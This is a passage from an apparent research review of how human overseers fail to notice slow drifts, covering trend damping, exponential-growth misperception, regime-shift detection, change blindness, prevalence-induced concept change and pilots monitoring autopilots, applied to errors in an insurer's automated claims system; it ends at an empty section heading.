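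People usually expect a rising series to rise less than its trend implies, and a falling series to fall less, which is called trend damping. One explanation is that they start from the last value and don't adjust far enough. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested this by showing people 50 points of simulated sales data and asking them to forecast the next eight. In one experiment the underlying trends were straight lines. One group saw five shallow to medium slopes and another saw five medium to steep ones, each with low noise (a standard deviation of 3 pixels on the screen) and high noise (10 pixels). The table gives the slopes of the lines and the average slopes of 243 people's forecasts, in pixels per observation.

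| True slope | Shallow set, low noise | Shallow set, high noise | Steep set, low noise | Steep set, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 | | |
| 1.4 | 1.77 | 1.87 | | |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.28 | | |
| 3.0 | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| 3.8 | 3.34 | 3.15 | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| 4.6 | | | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| 5.4 | | | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | | | 5.42 | 4.89 |

People flattened the steep trends but exaggerated the shallow ones. Adjusting too little from the last value would explain only the flattening. People's forecasts also depended on the other lines they had seen. With high noise, they forecast 2.78 for the line with a slope of 3.0 when the other lines were shallower, and 3.51 when the others were steeper.

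The top row is the one relevant to slow drift. With high noise, a slope of 0.6 is 0.06 sigma per observation, close to the 0.05 sigma a day in the earlier example. Fifty such readings give strong evidence of a trend, with a d′ of about 6 even without a baseline. People's forecasts rose twice as fast as the data, but some of that rise must have come from the steeper lines they had just seen, so it is doubtful how much of it they read off the graph.

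Harvey and Reimers therefore gave another 1,265 people a single series each. Participants still damped straight and accelerating trends, so mixing slopes in one session does not fully explain the damping. The exaggeration of flattening curves was weaker, and it disappeared when the analysis included every participant's forecasts. The only straight trend in this experiment had a slope of 6 pixels per observation, about as steep as the steepest in the table. It remains unknown whether someone who sees only one slow drift would exaggerate it, damp it or take it for a level series.

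Harvey and Reimers regard damping trends as a sensible habit. Growth in nature usually slows as resources run short, and statisticians who damped the trends in collections of 1,001 and 3,003 real series made better long-range forecasts. Damping helps most when a series is noisy, which is also when people do more of it. How much people damp seems to depend on their experience. In a 1983 study by Keren, Israelis damped rising food prices much less than Canadians did, which he attributed to the Israelis' experience of higher inflation.

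The defence works for the average series, but the one an overseer is watching may not be average. An unrepaired fault, for example, has no particular reason to level off. Axis labels also affect forecasts. People who saw a series described as losses forecast slightly lower values than people who saw it described as profits, by about 2.5 pixels. Harvey and Reimers suggest that people are optimistic or expect someone to act to reverse a bad trend. That expectation would be a problem in an overseer, who may be the person meant to act.

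Damping seems to come more from beliefs about the future than from a failure to see the slope. When people draw a line through existing points, they make it too steep. In *Beware of Validation by Eye* (2024), participants also accepted more than half of the lines that were too steep, even at the largest error tested. The scatter plots had real slopes, but they did not show slow change over time.

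People who are slow to notice real changes can also extend trends that do not exist. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes research in which students forecast artificial series containing sudden changes of level. The students detected the changes more slowly than simple smoothing formulas did, and they extrapolated from random noise.

The way data are plotted can make people more likely to see a trend. Warming, for example, looks more striking on a graph that records only whether a lake froze. *The Effect of Smoothing on the Interpretation of Time Series Data* (2023) asked people whether COVID-19 figures had a trend or were constant over the whole period. Adding a line that showed the average of the past seven days raised the share of "trend" answers by 9 percentage points. The line may have helped people see real trends, but averaging also introduces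 strong autocorrelation. Neighbouring averages share six of their seven days, so their autocorrelation is about 0.86 even when the daily figures are independent. This is slightly higher than in the flood graphs that drew the most false alarms.

### Exponential growth

A drift can also speed up, for instance when each error causes further errors. Wagenaar and Sagaria showed in 1975 that people do underestimate future growth in such cases. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that a simple model fits people's forecasts well. If a series grows in proportion to e^(bx), where x is time, people continue it as though the rate were βb instead of b, with β typically below 0.2. Showing them more of the series did not improve their forecasts.

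*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) gives the example of an index that reads 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Five years later it would reach 22,026. Someone with a β of 0.2 would expect it to grow by 22 percent a year instead of 172 percent, and so to reach about 400. People underestimated the change considerably less when they saw the same process as a decreasing series. An overseer might therefore plot the number of claims settled per error, which falls as errors become more frequent.

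An index that nearly triples every year changes quickly, while growth that is slow at first looks like a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend linear and exponential trends in scatter plots with varying amounts of noise. Participants extended the linear trends precisely and with little bias, but often underestimated the exponential ones. The lack of damping on linear trends can be consistent with Harvey and Reimers, because flattened steep slopes and exaggerated shallow ones can average out to almost no bias.

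Suppose the insurer's 40 daily errors grow by 3 percent a week. After eight weeks there are about 51 a day. A straight line continued from the first week's increase gives 50, a difference far too small to see in noise of 6 errors. After a year there are 186 a day, while the straight line gives 102. An overseer who noticed the rise early and carefully extended it in a straight line would therefore predict little more than half the daily errors at the end of the year.

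## Experiments in which data arrive one point at a time

Someone who receives one figure a day and has no chart must compare each new figure with what they remember of the earlier ones. To study this, psychologists show people a series one value at a time and ask what they believe after each one. People sometimes overreact to new values and sometimes underreact, depending largely on the kind of process they are watching.

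### Has the urn changed?

In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) had 40 people watch a computer draw balls from an urn that held mostly red ones. Before each of ten draws, the computer might switch permanently to a second urn that held mostly blue ones. After each draw, people stated the probability that the switch had happened. The screen always showed the chance of a switch and the mix of colours in each urn, so people had enough information to calculate the right answer.

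The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that the switch has happened divided by the probability that it has not. Let q be the chance of a switch before each draw, and let d be how many times likelier a blue ball is from the second urn than from the first. After a blue ball:

new odds = d × (old odds + q)/(1 − q)

After a red ball, the observer divides the odds by d instead of multiplying by it. Suppose q is 2 percent, one urn is 60 percent red and the other is 60 percent blue, so d is 1.5. The odds start at zero. The chance of a switch before the first draw raises them to 0.02/0.98, or 0.020, and a blue ball then raises them to 0.031, a probability of 3 percent. A second blue ball raises the odds to 1.5 × 0.051/0.98, or 0.077, a probability of 7 percent.

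In the second system, q is 20 percent and the urns are 90 percent red and 90 percent blue, so d is 9. The first blue ball puts the odds of a switch at 2.25, a probability of 69 percent, and the second raises them to 27.6, or 96 percent. The same two balls are very weak evidence in the first system, where it takes seven blue balls in a row to make a switch more likely than not.

People's answers differed less between systems than they should have. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people respond mainly to the latest signals and give too little weight to how precise the system's signals are and how often the system changes. If they are right, people will under-react most, relative to the correct answer, in unstable systems with precise signals and over-react most in stable systems with noisy ones. The idea builds on Griffin and Tversky's 1992 finding that people weighing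 evidence attend more to how striking it is than to how reliable it is.

Massey and Wu measured the neglect by fitting a version of the formula in which people could misjudge both q and d. The typical person behaved roughly as though a 2 percent chance of a switch were 3.4 percent and a 20 percent chance were 10 percent. The typical person also treated balls with a d of 1.5 as though their d were about 2.1, and balls with a d of 9 as though it were about 5.5.

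The raw answers support the idea less clearly. In the most unstable and precise system, a blue ball should typically have raised people's stated probability by 23 percentage points, but it raised it by 12. In the most stable and noisy system, it should have raised it by 6 points, but it raised it by 2. People under-reacted in both systems, and proportionally slightly more in the second. The pattern appears only if one measures the gap in percentage points, as Massey and Wu do.

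Their second experiment is more convincing because they chose sequences for which the right answer after six balls was nearly the same in every system, so random error alone could not produce differences between systems. The 32 students' answers still tended to be too high in the stable, noisy systems and too low in the unstable, precise ones.

In a third experiment, 50 students guessed the colour of the next ball. They should have guessed blue as soon as the chance of a switch passed 50 percent. In the most stable and noisy system, they first guessed blue when the true chance of a switch was only 11 percent on average. In the most unstable and precise system, they first did so at 90 percent.

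These two figures exaggerate the error. In the precise system, a single blue ball raises the probability to at least 75 percent, so even a perfect observer would score well above 50. In the noisy system, the probability rarely exceeds 50 percent within ten draws, so almost any guess of blue counts as an overreaction. Some students may have sometimes guessed blue because two in five balls were blue, without believing that anything had changed.

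### Does experience correct the error?

The people in these experiments met a new system in almost every trial, so they had little chance to get used to any one system. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to Detect Change*, therefore kept each of 240 people in one system for 20 trials of ten balls. After every trial they told people whether and when the switch had happened. Average earnings rose from 84 to 87 percent of what perfect calculation would have earned. Most of the learning took place in systems with precise signals, and people who saw the noisiest signals hardly improved.

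Li and his co-authors suggest that people learn poorly from noisy signals. A blue ball makes people suspect a switch, and then a red one often eases that suspicion, whether or not a switch has happened. People learned less in systems where this happened more often. The frequency of these reversals accounted for 40 percent of the differences in learning between systems, although only twelve systems were compared. Someone monitoring a noisy process gets the same kind of feedback, and usually nobody tells them afterwards when the process really changed.

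Another reason for the lack of improvement is that people who saw the noisiest signals gave them about the right weight from the start. By the last four trials, the weight that people in the more stable systems gave to the chance of a switch also did not differ reliably from the correct one. The remaining errors in the fitted weights were mainly under-reactions to the more precise signals and to the higher chances of a switch. So the evidence that people over-react in stable, noisy systems is weaker for people with some experience of them.

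### Forecasting a level that can move

An urn switches all at once. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, came closer to ordinary monitoring by asking students to forecast demand for a product one period at a time. Temporary shocks affected demand in a single period, while permanent ones moved its underlying level. A good forecaster can use the delta rule here, moving the forecast by a fraction a of the latest error. If n is the size of the temporary shocks and c that of the permanent ones, the best fraction is:

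a = 2/(1 + √(1 + 4n²/c²))

In the stable condition, which has no permanent shocks, the best value of a is 0, because every error is noise and the forecast should not change. In the unstable condition, with permanent shocks of 40 and temporary ones of 10, it is 0.94. The students' weights were 0.39 in the stable condition and 0.70 in the unstable one. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, repeated both conditions online with 274 students at two universities. They found weights of 0.37 and 0.29 in the stable condition and 0.79 at both universities in the unstable one. These students also overreacted to errors in the stable condition and underreacted in the unstable one, but by a little less. According to Kremer and colleagues, such misjudgments reduce forecast accuracy more in stable environments than in unstable ones.

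### What this predicts for a slow drift

The processes that organisations monitor are often stable for months and noisy from day to day, so system neglect predicts that their overseers will over-react. This can make a drift harder to notice, because an overseer who over-reacts quickly adjusts her expectation to the drifting readings. For the delta-rule observer with a weight of 0.2, a drift of 0.05 sigma a day gave an average surprise of at most 0.25 sigma. With the students' weight of 0.39, the expectation is less than three days behind the readings, and the limit falls to 0.13 sigma. Ordinary high readings still surprise the overseer about as much as they did before the drift, so any alarms she raises will have little to do with it.

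In the stable condition, though, the students also did something that would help. The equation describing their forecasts includes a pull towards a level of about 500, presumably the true average demand. In each period, this pull moved the forecast back by about 30 percent of its distance from that level, and by 47 and 55 percent in the two replications. The students adjusted their forecasts in response to the latest error but also kept some memory of the normal level, which works like a fixed baseline.

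If that pull stayed in place during a drift, the gap would keep growing. Ignoring the equation's smaller terms, the overseer's expectation would rise each day by 0.39/(0.39 + 0.30), or 57 percent, of the daily drift. On day 60, with the process 3 sigma above its old level, the overseer would expect a reading about 1.3 sigma too low, which is ten times the gap there would be without the pull. But the average never moved in the stable condition, so the experiment cannot show whether people's memory of it would last through a drift. The pull was practically absent in the unstable condition.

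### Estimates that stay put and then jump

The delta rule implies that people revise their expectation after every reading, but some experiments seem to contradict this. In 2014, Gallistel and colleagues had people draw coloured rings from a box on a computer screen and set a slider to their estimate of the proportion of one colour in the box. The experimenters sometimes replaced the box without telling them. People left the slider alone for many draws, then moved it by a small or a large step, and on the whole their estimates stayed close to the true proportion. They could also press one button to report that the box had changed and another to take the report back.

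Gallistel and colleagues concluded that people hold a definite belief about the box and test it against what they see. They keep the belief as long as it explains the recent rings well enough. When it no longer does, they either correct it, decide that the box has changed, or decide that an earlier change they reported never happened. To take back an old report, they must remember some of the sequence, whereas the delta rule requires no such memory.

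The true proportion in that experiment also moved in jumps, which might be why people's estimates did. In 2017, Ricci and Gallistel therefore varied the proportion smoothly. For four of their nine participants, it rose and fell in a regular wave that repeated every 200 draws, but their estimates still moved in steps. After each turning point, these participants took an average of 31.5 draws to start moving the slider in the right direction, and by then the proportion had changed by about 23 percentage points.

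Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2023), in *Further perceptions of probability*, defended the older view. They reanalysed the published data and found a better explanation, in which people have a private estimate that changes with every ring but move the slider only when enough evidence has built up in a separate process. Moving the slider took effort, while leaving it alone took one click, so some of the steps could come from people avoiding that effort.

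They tested this in a later paper also called *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024). Sixty people made 2,000 draws each while the proportion followed a slower wave of 500 draws. Half of them learned at the start that the contents of the box might change. Half had a slider that followed the mouse, so giving a new estimate took hardly more work than repeating the old one.

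| | Average error (percentage points) | Average draws between changes of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Not told of changes, easy slider | 28 | 8 |
| Not told of changes, effortful slider | 31 | 40 |
| Told of changes, easy slider | 26 | 5 |
| Told of changes, effortful slider | 16 | 10 |
| Ricci and Gallistel's four participants (told, effortful slider, faster wave) | 16 | 12 |

The easy slider made people revise their estimates much more often, so effort explains part of why people leave their estimates unchanged. But it did not make the estimates more accurate, and the only group to match the accuracy in Ricci and Gallistel's experiment used a slider that took effort to move. Forsgren and colleagues suspect that an awkward slider leads people to think they are not supposed to move it often.

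Whether people had heard beforehand that the box might change matters more for oversight. Those who had not were wrong by about 30 percentage points on average. If the wave covered the full range from 0 to 100 percent, as in Ricci and Gallistel's experiment, someone who left the slider at 50 percent throughout would have been wrong by about 32. An overseer with no reason to expect drift starts out knowing as little as these participants did, and nobody asks her for a new estimate after every reading.

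### How long each kind of observer would take

The two accounts imply different delays for the earlier example, a drift of 0.05 sigma a day that the best method detects in about 22 days. On Gallistel's account, a belief that the observer does not revise serves as a fixed baseline while evidence against it accumulates. If she compares it with the average of all readings since the last change she noticed, and the drift begins just after that change, d′ reaches 3 on day 24 of the drift. If 100 stable days came first, they dilute the average, and d′ does not reach 3 until day 37 of the drift. She may also make small corrections to her belief without thinking that anything has changed, and each correction moves the baseline towards the drifting data.

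On Forsgren's account, observers continuously adjust their private estimate as the data drift and delay only the visible response. Suppose the estimate has a weight of 0.2 and the observer moves the slider once it differs from her estimate by 1 sigma. Without noise, she would first move it on about day 24, and then every 20 days. She would make the first move sooner if reporting were easier. However, each move only updates a number, and she could make several without realising that they add up to a trend.

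An observer who learns at two speeds could notice the drift itself. In one version of the delta rule, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and relies on the fast one when the slow one's errors grow large. With illustrative weights of 0.02 and 0.2, the difference between the two estimates would reach three times its own noise on about day 30. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, found that this two-speed version best described how people judged an automated aid, but people varied considerably in how they learned.

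## Experiments on slowly changing scenes and slowly changing standards

In the slider experiments, people had to infer a change from a sample of coloured rings. People often miss large, gradual changes to a picture, a voice or a pressure on the skin, even though changes they can perceive directly should be easier to notice. When people sort items into categories, such as acceptable and unacceptable, the boundary they use can also shift without their intending it.

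### Pictures that change while people search them

Change blindness is the failure to see a large change in a scene. Until 2000, experiments on it had always hidden the change behind an interruption, such as a blank screen or an eye movement. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer removed the interruption in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (2000). They made 12-second films from photographs of natural scenes. In each film, one object, such as a chimney, faded in or out or changed colour. Participants searched for the change and then clicked where they thought it was.

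For comparison, other people saw the first picture for about 11 seconds, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the changed picture. Another group saw only one picture from each pair and guessed what would change. Nine people saw one picture replace the other instantly.

| Correct clicks | Object appears or disappears | Object changes colour |
|---|---|---|
| Instant change | 97% | 92% |
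| Gradual change over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| Change during a blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| Guess from a single picture | 16% | 20% |

Some clicks landed in the right place by luck. If participants guessed as well as the guessing group when they saw no change, they noticed about 57 percent of the gradual appearances and disappearances, and only 14 percent of the gradual colour changes. Larger changes were no easier to find, although the changed area ranged from 0.4 to 9.5 percent of the picture in the first experiment.

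Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, gave participants less of a hint, as they knew only that some features might change. They watched a cartoon scene for 20 seconds. A large central object, such as a car, slowly changed colour over 16 of those seconds, while one to three other changes each took a second. Afterwards, participants described any changes they had noticed. The 923 people in the analysis reported 12 percent of the slow changes and 44 percent of the quick ones.

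In follow-up experiments with five videos per person, people reported fewer than 1 percent of the slow changes. The figure would be higher for typical videos, because the researchers had picked six whose slow change nobody had reported before. People who saw videos without any quick changes still reported only 4 of 174 slow ones, so distraction by the quick changes does not seem to be the cause. Between 60 and 80 percent of people reported the same kinds of colour change when they happened quickly, so the colours were not too similar either.

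People found far more of the slow changes in the 2000 experiment than in Frey's, probably in part because they had to click somewhere. Frey's participants could say that they had noticed nothing, just as an overseer can.

### Voices and pressure on the skin

Gradual changes in a voice are also easy to miss. In one experiment, 80 people listened to a story for about 100 seconds and counted the speaker's breaths while the pitch of the voice rose or fell by three semitones. Afterwards, 38 said the voice had not changed. In a second experiment, 54 percent of people who were simply listening noticed the change, compared with 84 percent of those who were told to listen for one.

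The warning seems to have improved what people heard as well as what they reported. Among people who reported a change, 94 percent of those who had been warned correctly said which way the pitch had moved, compared with 74 percent of the others. The question about direction matters because every recording contained a change, so the warning might only have made people readier to say yes. When other listeners heard the first and last sentences one after the other, they were right 95 percent of the time about whether the pitch was the same.

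In *Influence of the Rate of Change upon the Perception of Differences*, Seashore describes work at Yale between 1895 and 1897 in which a small rod pressed on a person's finger with a weight of 5 grams. The pressure then rose steadily, and the person said "up" when sure it had increased. Thirteen people took part, and seven people had their threshold for an instant increase measured separately.

| Rise per second (grams) | Increase when noticed (grams) | Time taken (seconds) |
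|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 3.2 | 17.7 |
| 1.10 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| 2.85 | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| 4.83 | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| 6.63 | 12.1 | 1.8 |
| Instant | 0.35 | |

A gradual rise in pressure had to be at least nine times as large as an instant one before people noticed it. Among the gradual rises, though, people noticed the slowest one at the smallest increase. Hesitation probably explains much of this, because at the fastest rate the pressure grew by more than 6 grams each second a person took to decide. Seashore also found that people became more sensitive the longer they waited for a change.

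When the pressure rose more slowly than about 0.18 grams per second, people did not reliably notice the rise. In preliminary trials with the slowest rates, they did not notice it at all, even when the increase was four to six times the original pressure. Seashore's explanation is that a constant light pressure feels lighter over time, so at some rate of increase the fading exactly cancels the rise and the pressure feels the same indefinitely. This resembles the delta rule, but it is sensory adaptation rather than learning.

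### Why a gradual change fails to draw attention

A sudden change in a scene produces a brief visual signal that automatically draws attention to the change. In the 12-second films, each of the 144 frames differed only slightly from the one before, so the change did not draw attention in this way. People could see it happening if they were already attending to the changing object. Otherwise they had to compare the scene with their memory of how it had looked.

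The results for colour changes suggest that people watching the films did not prepare for that comparison. People noticed more colour changes when a blank screen separated the two pictures than when a film showed the whole change. Simons and colleagues suspect that people who expected a blank screen memorised the first picture, while people watching a film expected any visible change to catch their eye. One woman in a pilot study chose to memorise the first frame, shut her eyes until the film was over and compared the last frame with what she remembered. She was in effect using a fixed baseline instead of a rolling one.

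The researchers call this account speculative, and Frey and colleagues still consider the mechanism an open question. People may, for example, search in a way that suits quick changes even when there are none.

People who repeatedly judge the same kind of signal show two opposing biases. In *Visual detection of time-varying signals*, Gordon, Marom and Brenner (2018) asked 16 people whether they saw a faint dark spot against a speckled background. In some series of 500 trials, the strength of the spot varied independently from trial to trial, and in others it changed slowly. People tended to repeat their last answer from one trial to the next, which the researchers call recency. Over longer stretches they tended to switch answers, which the researchers attribute to adaptation. In their model, the tendency to switch depends on a running average of past signals, which follows a delta rule with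 a weight of about 0.04.

During a slow drift, recency would prolong a run of "nothing unusual" answers. Adaptation would eventually end the run, but not necessarily because of the drift. In the slowest series, the point at which people switched their answer was almost unrelated to the strength of the spot.

### When a category widens

People who see every case clearly can still miss that things are getting worse if their standard for a bad case shifts. In the 2018 paper *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range. For some students, this share then fell in stages to 6 percent. By the end, these students were calling some intermediate dots blue that they had earlier said were not. Students who kept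 seeing equal shares did not change their judgments.

Other students did the same with faces. When threatening faces became rare, they began calling milder faces threatening. In the experiment closest to oversight, 84 students acted as an ethics board and judged 240 short research proposals. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to 4 percent, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

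Students' judgments still shifted when they were told that blue dots would become rarer, and when they were asked to stay consistent and the five most consistent were offered a $10 bonus. Judging by the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model, the shift was about 30 percent smaller with the request and the bonus than with neither, and about 25 percent larger with the request alone than with neither.

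The speed of the change did not seem to affect how much people's standards shifted. The share of blue dots fell in stages for one group and all at once for another, and the two groups' judgments shifted by about the same amount. The experiment had only 37 students, split into three groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

One explanation comes from range-frequency theory, an older idea that people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among recent items. A borderline dot is bluer than about 50 percent of the others when half the dots are blue, but bluer than 94 percent when only 6 percent are blue, so it seems bluer in the second case. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the colour shift in two experiments and found that the theory could predict its size and time course.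 Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), also cite an experiment by Levari in which extending the range of the rarer category reduced or removed the shift, as the theory implies.

### Feedback can reverse the shift

These results seem to contradict a large body of research on rare targets. People who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons miss more of them when weapons are rare, because they become less willing to report one. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that the same people can show both effects. Their 51 participants judged dots while the share of blue ones dropped from 50 to 10 percent. Without feedback, they called more dots blue, as in the 2018 experiments. When the computer told them whether each answer was right, they called fewer dots blue. Their ability to tell blue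 dots from the others hardly changed in either condition, so feedback determined whether they became more or less willing to call a dot blue.

The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "not blue" increasingly often, and compensate by saying "blue" more readily. People with feedback learn that most of their errors are now false alarms, and become stricter about what they call blue. People's beliefs about their errors may affect their judgments more than the errors themselves do. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a breast-screening task in which feedback that exaggerated the number of missed cancers made people report cancer too readily.

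Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern when people searched for a T among Ls. When targets were rare, they missed more targets with feedback and raised more false alarms without it.

The widening is weaker with realistic material. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, neither experts nor novices changed their criterion significantly without feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found at most a weak shift. The effect also varies with who is judging and what they are judging. Ammalainen and Eppinger note in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that older adults in particular seem not to show it, and according to Albrecht and Spektor it appears in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

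### When bad cases become more common

Nearly all of these experiments made the cases people were looking for rarer, whereas bad cases become more common in a worsening process. The fifth of the seven studies by Levari and colleagues instead raised the share of blue dots from 6 to 50 percent, and students became less likely to call intermediate dots blue. If this holds for errors, then as errors become more common, reviewers will start to accept borderline cases, and their counts will understate the problem. The evidence is thin because the study used only dots and had only 22 students, about half of whom saw the share rise.

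In one condition of a later experiment on body size, thin bodies became more common, so the category people were judging, "overweight", became rarer, as in most of the original studies. The condition was called "increasing prevalence", but it did not test what happens when the judged category becomes more common. According to PsyPost's *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin* (2022), few of the women in that condition at first called a body with a normal body mass index of 23.35 overweight, but a quarter did so by the end. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, did not find a significant effect with 201 women in 2024. It considers this weak evidence against the original result, because the images most likely to show the shift appeared too rarely.

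Range-frequency theory suggests that a rising share of errors should affect reviewers' judgment more when it shifts a borderline claim's rank further among the claims they see. The insurer's system wrongly settles 4 percent of re-checked claims at first and 6.6 percent half a year later. A borderline claim then goes from looking worse than 96 percent of the others to looking worse than 93 percent, which should hardly affect anyone's judgment. The shift could be much larger for a reviewer who sees only claims that another system has flagged. If the share of these that are truly wrong rises from 30 to 60 percent, a borderline claim goes from looking worse than 70 percent of the others to only 40 percent.

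With feedback, the reviewer's criterion should move the other way, and she should report borderline cases more readily as errors become common, although Lyu and her co-authors did not test a rising share of errors. Few reviewers get such feedback, because a human check is needed only when the right answer isn't already known. *When experience does not promote expertise* makes this point about security staff who check identity documents.

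### Estimates that creep upwards

In 2009 Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman published experiments that seem to directly test how well people oversee a slow decline. Participants acted as auditors, approving or rejecting another person's estimates of the money in jars of coins. The estimates became inflated in small steps in one condition and abruptly in another. Auditors were more likely to approve inflated estimates when the change had been gradual. Gino and Bazerman concluded that this was at least partly because people had failed to notice the inflation, rather than noticing and tolerating it.

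The result is plausible because the delta-rule observer would behave in the same way, but there are reasons to be cautious about the evidence. In 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies the misconduct. Harvard's conclusion does not show that anything is wrong with the 2009 experiments, but they should carry little weight unless independent laboratories can reproduce them. The comparison of sudden and gradual changes in the share of blue dots found no difference, though it measured where people drew a line between colours, not whether they challenged someone's figures.

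### From seconds to months

An overseer who checks a figure once a day sees no movement on the screen, whether the process has changed suddenly or slowly, so the missing visual signal cannot explain why she overlooks a drift. She is more like the people who saw a blank screen between two pictures, except that her gap lasts a day and the figures also fluctuate. A sudden change is easier for her to notice only because it makes a bigger difference between one day and the next. The missing signal is more relevant to someone who watches continuously, for example on a video feed.

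It is less clear how adaptation carries over to daily readings, because nobody knows what determines its pace. The running average in the model by Gordon and colleagues reaches back about 24 trials, which took people around a minute. If adaptation depends on the number of observations, the same average would cover more than three weeks of daily readings. A drift of 0.05 sigma a day would then produce an average surprise of up to about 1.2 sigma, compared with 0.25 sigma for the observer with a weight of 0.2. If adaptation depends on clock time, it would wear off long before the next reading. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because its trials were only seconds apart.

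The category experiments are closer in scale to real work, since staff who re-check 1,000 claims a day make as many judgments as the students did with the dots. Albrecht and Spektor point out that nobody knows whether the shift lasts or only reflects the items a person has just seen. In the skin-lesion study, the shift carried over somewhat within a session, as people who had seen few targets and received feedback remained stricter in the next block of trials. But even a short-lived shift could keep reviewers from noticing a drift that takes months, because their standard would change with each day's mix of cases as it got worse.

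The listeners who heard the first and last sentences together easily noticed a change that about half of the others had missed. Reviewers could make a similar comparison by judging some of January's claims again in June, mixed in with new ones so that nobody knows which are old. If they pass claims in June that they rejected in January, their standard has changed.

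## Simulator and laboratory studies of automation that fails quietly

A reviewer who re-judges January's claims is checking her own standard, but an overseer more often has to notice when a machine she relies on gets worse. Researchers have studied this in flight simulators since the 1960s, and more recently with computer tasks in which an automated adviser becomes more or less accurate without warning.

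### Slow failures and dead ones in the cockpit

In 1997 Beringer and Harris had 24 pilots fly a simulator in which the autopilot or an instrument failed. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people detect failures, gives the range of the pilots' response times.

| Malfunction | Fastest to slowest response (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Aircraft rolls at 12 to 15 degrees per second | 1.09 to 4.88 |
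| Nose pitches down rapidly | 3.6 to 15.8 |
| Pitch drifts at 0.2 degrees per second | 0.33 to 73.7 |
| Attitude indicator drifts slowly | 12.7 to 263 |

The attitude indicator shows how the aircraft is tilted relative to the horizon. If the indicator drifts, a pilot who trusts it will tilt the aircraft to match, and can discover the fault only by comparing the indicator with other instruments. One pilot took more than four minutes to discover the fault.

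The response times exaggerate the difference between fast and slow failures, because the aircraft moves less in each second of a slow one. At 12 degrees per second, the aircraft had rolled 13 degrees by the time the quickest pilot responded. The pitch drift takes more than a minute to move the nose that far, although 13 degrees of pitch can be more dangerous than 13 degrees of roll. The response after 0.33 seconds was probably luck, since the nose had moved less than a tenth of a degree.

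An automatic system that stops working can also be harder to notice than one that drifts slowly. In 1968 Vreuls and colleagues compared an autopilot that pushed the aircraft off course by a quarter of a degree per second with one that stopped controlling it. Pilots on their final approach missed 5 of 216 slow drifts and 39 of 216 shutdowns. Without a caution light, they took an average of 7 seconds to detect a drift and 16 to detect a shutdown. This is probably because a drift produces a growing error, while an aircraft whose autopilot has stopped flies much as before until the wind or the approach requires a correction. Similarly, if the insurer's fraud check stopped running, nothing would look different until a fraudulent claim came in.

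### Controlling a system or watching it

Early experiments disagreed about whether people notice a fault sooner when they fly by hand or when they watch an autopilot. Flying by hand lets them feel how the aircraft responds, but watching an autopilot leaves them more attention to spare.

In 1977 Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots make simulated landings with no visibility, controlling both axes of flight, one of them or neither. The pilots took longer to detect a failure in an axis they were controlling by hand than in one they weren't, and the only failures they missed were in axes they were controlling. Kessel and Wickens found the opposite in experiments that began in 1978. Their participants steered a marker after a moving target, or watched an automatic system do it, and pressed a trigger when the marker began to respond differently. People who were steering detected the change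 faster and more accurately than people who were watching.

Kessel and Wickens thought this was due to the feel of the joystick, but when they removed its resistance, people who were steering detected changes just as well. Watching and steering were also demanding in different ways. Doing mental arithmetic at the same time made people worse at detecting changes when they were watching, whereas a second steering task made them worse when they were steering.

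In 1981 Rouse suggested how both results could be right. Controlling a system helps a person notice a fault if the controls provide clues to it and the person has enough attention left to use them. Otherwise it only adds work. Following a target on a screen meets both conditions, while landing in zero visibility may leave a pilot with no attention to spare.

Most later results suggest that people handle failures better when they stay involved in the task. In experiments that Parasuraman and colleagues summarised in 1996, people did two tasks by hand while also looking after an engine display. They detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they ran the engine task themselves, and less than 40 percent when they monitored an automated system that did it. Pilots detected less than 60 percent in the automated condition. People detect more failures when automation fails often, but *Automation-Induced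 Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which they still did worse with unreliable automation than by hand. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues in which routine performance improved as automation took over more of the work, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed.

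Missed errors also distort the record that an overseer relies on to notice slow change. Suppose the insurer's staff catch 70 percent of wrong decisions when they work through each claim themselves and 40 percent when they read over the system's reasoning. If they switched to reading while the number of wrong decisions rose from 40 a day to 70, they would find 28 a day both before and after.

### An inspection aid that becomes slightly less reliable

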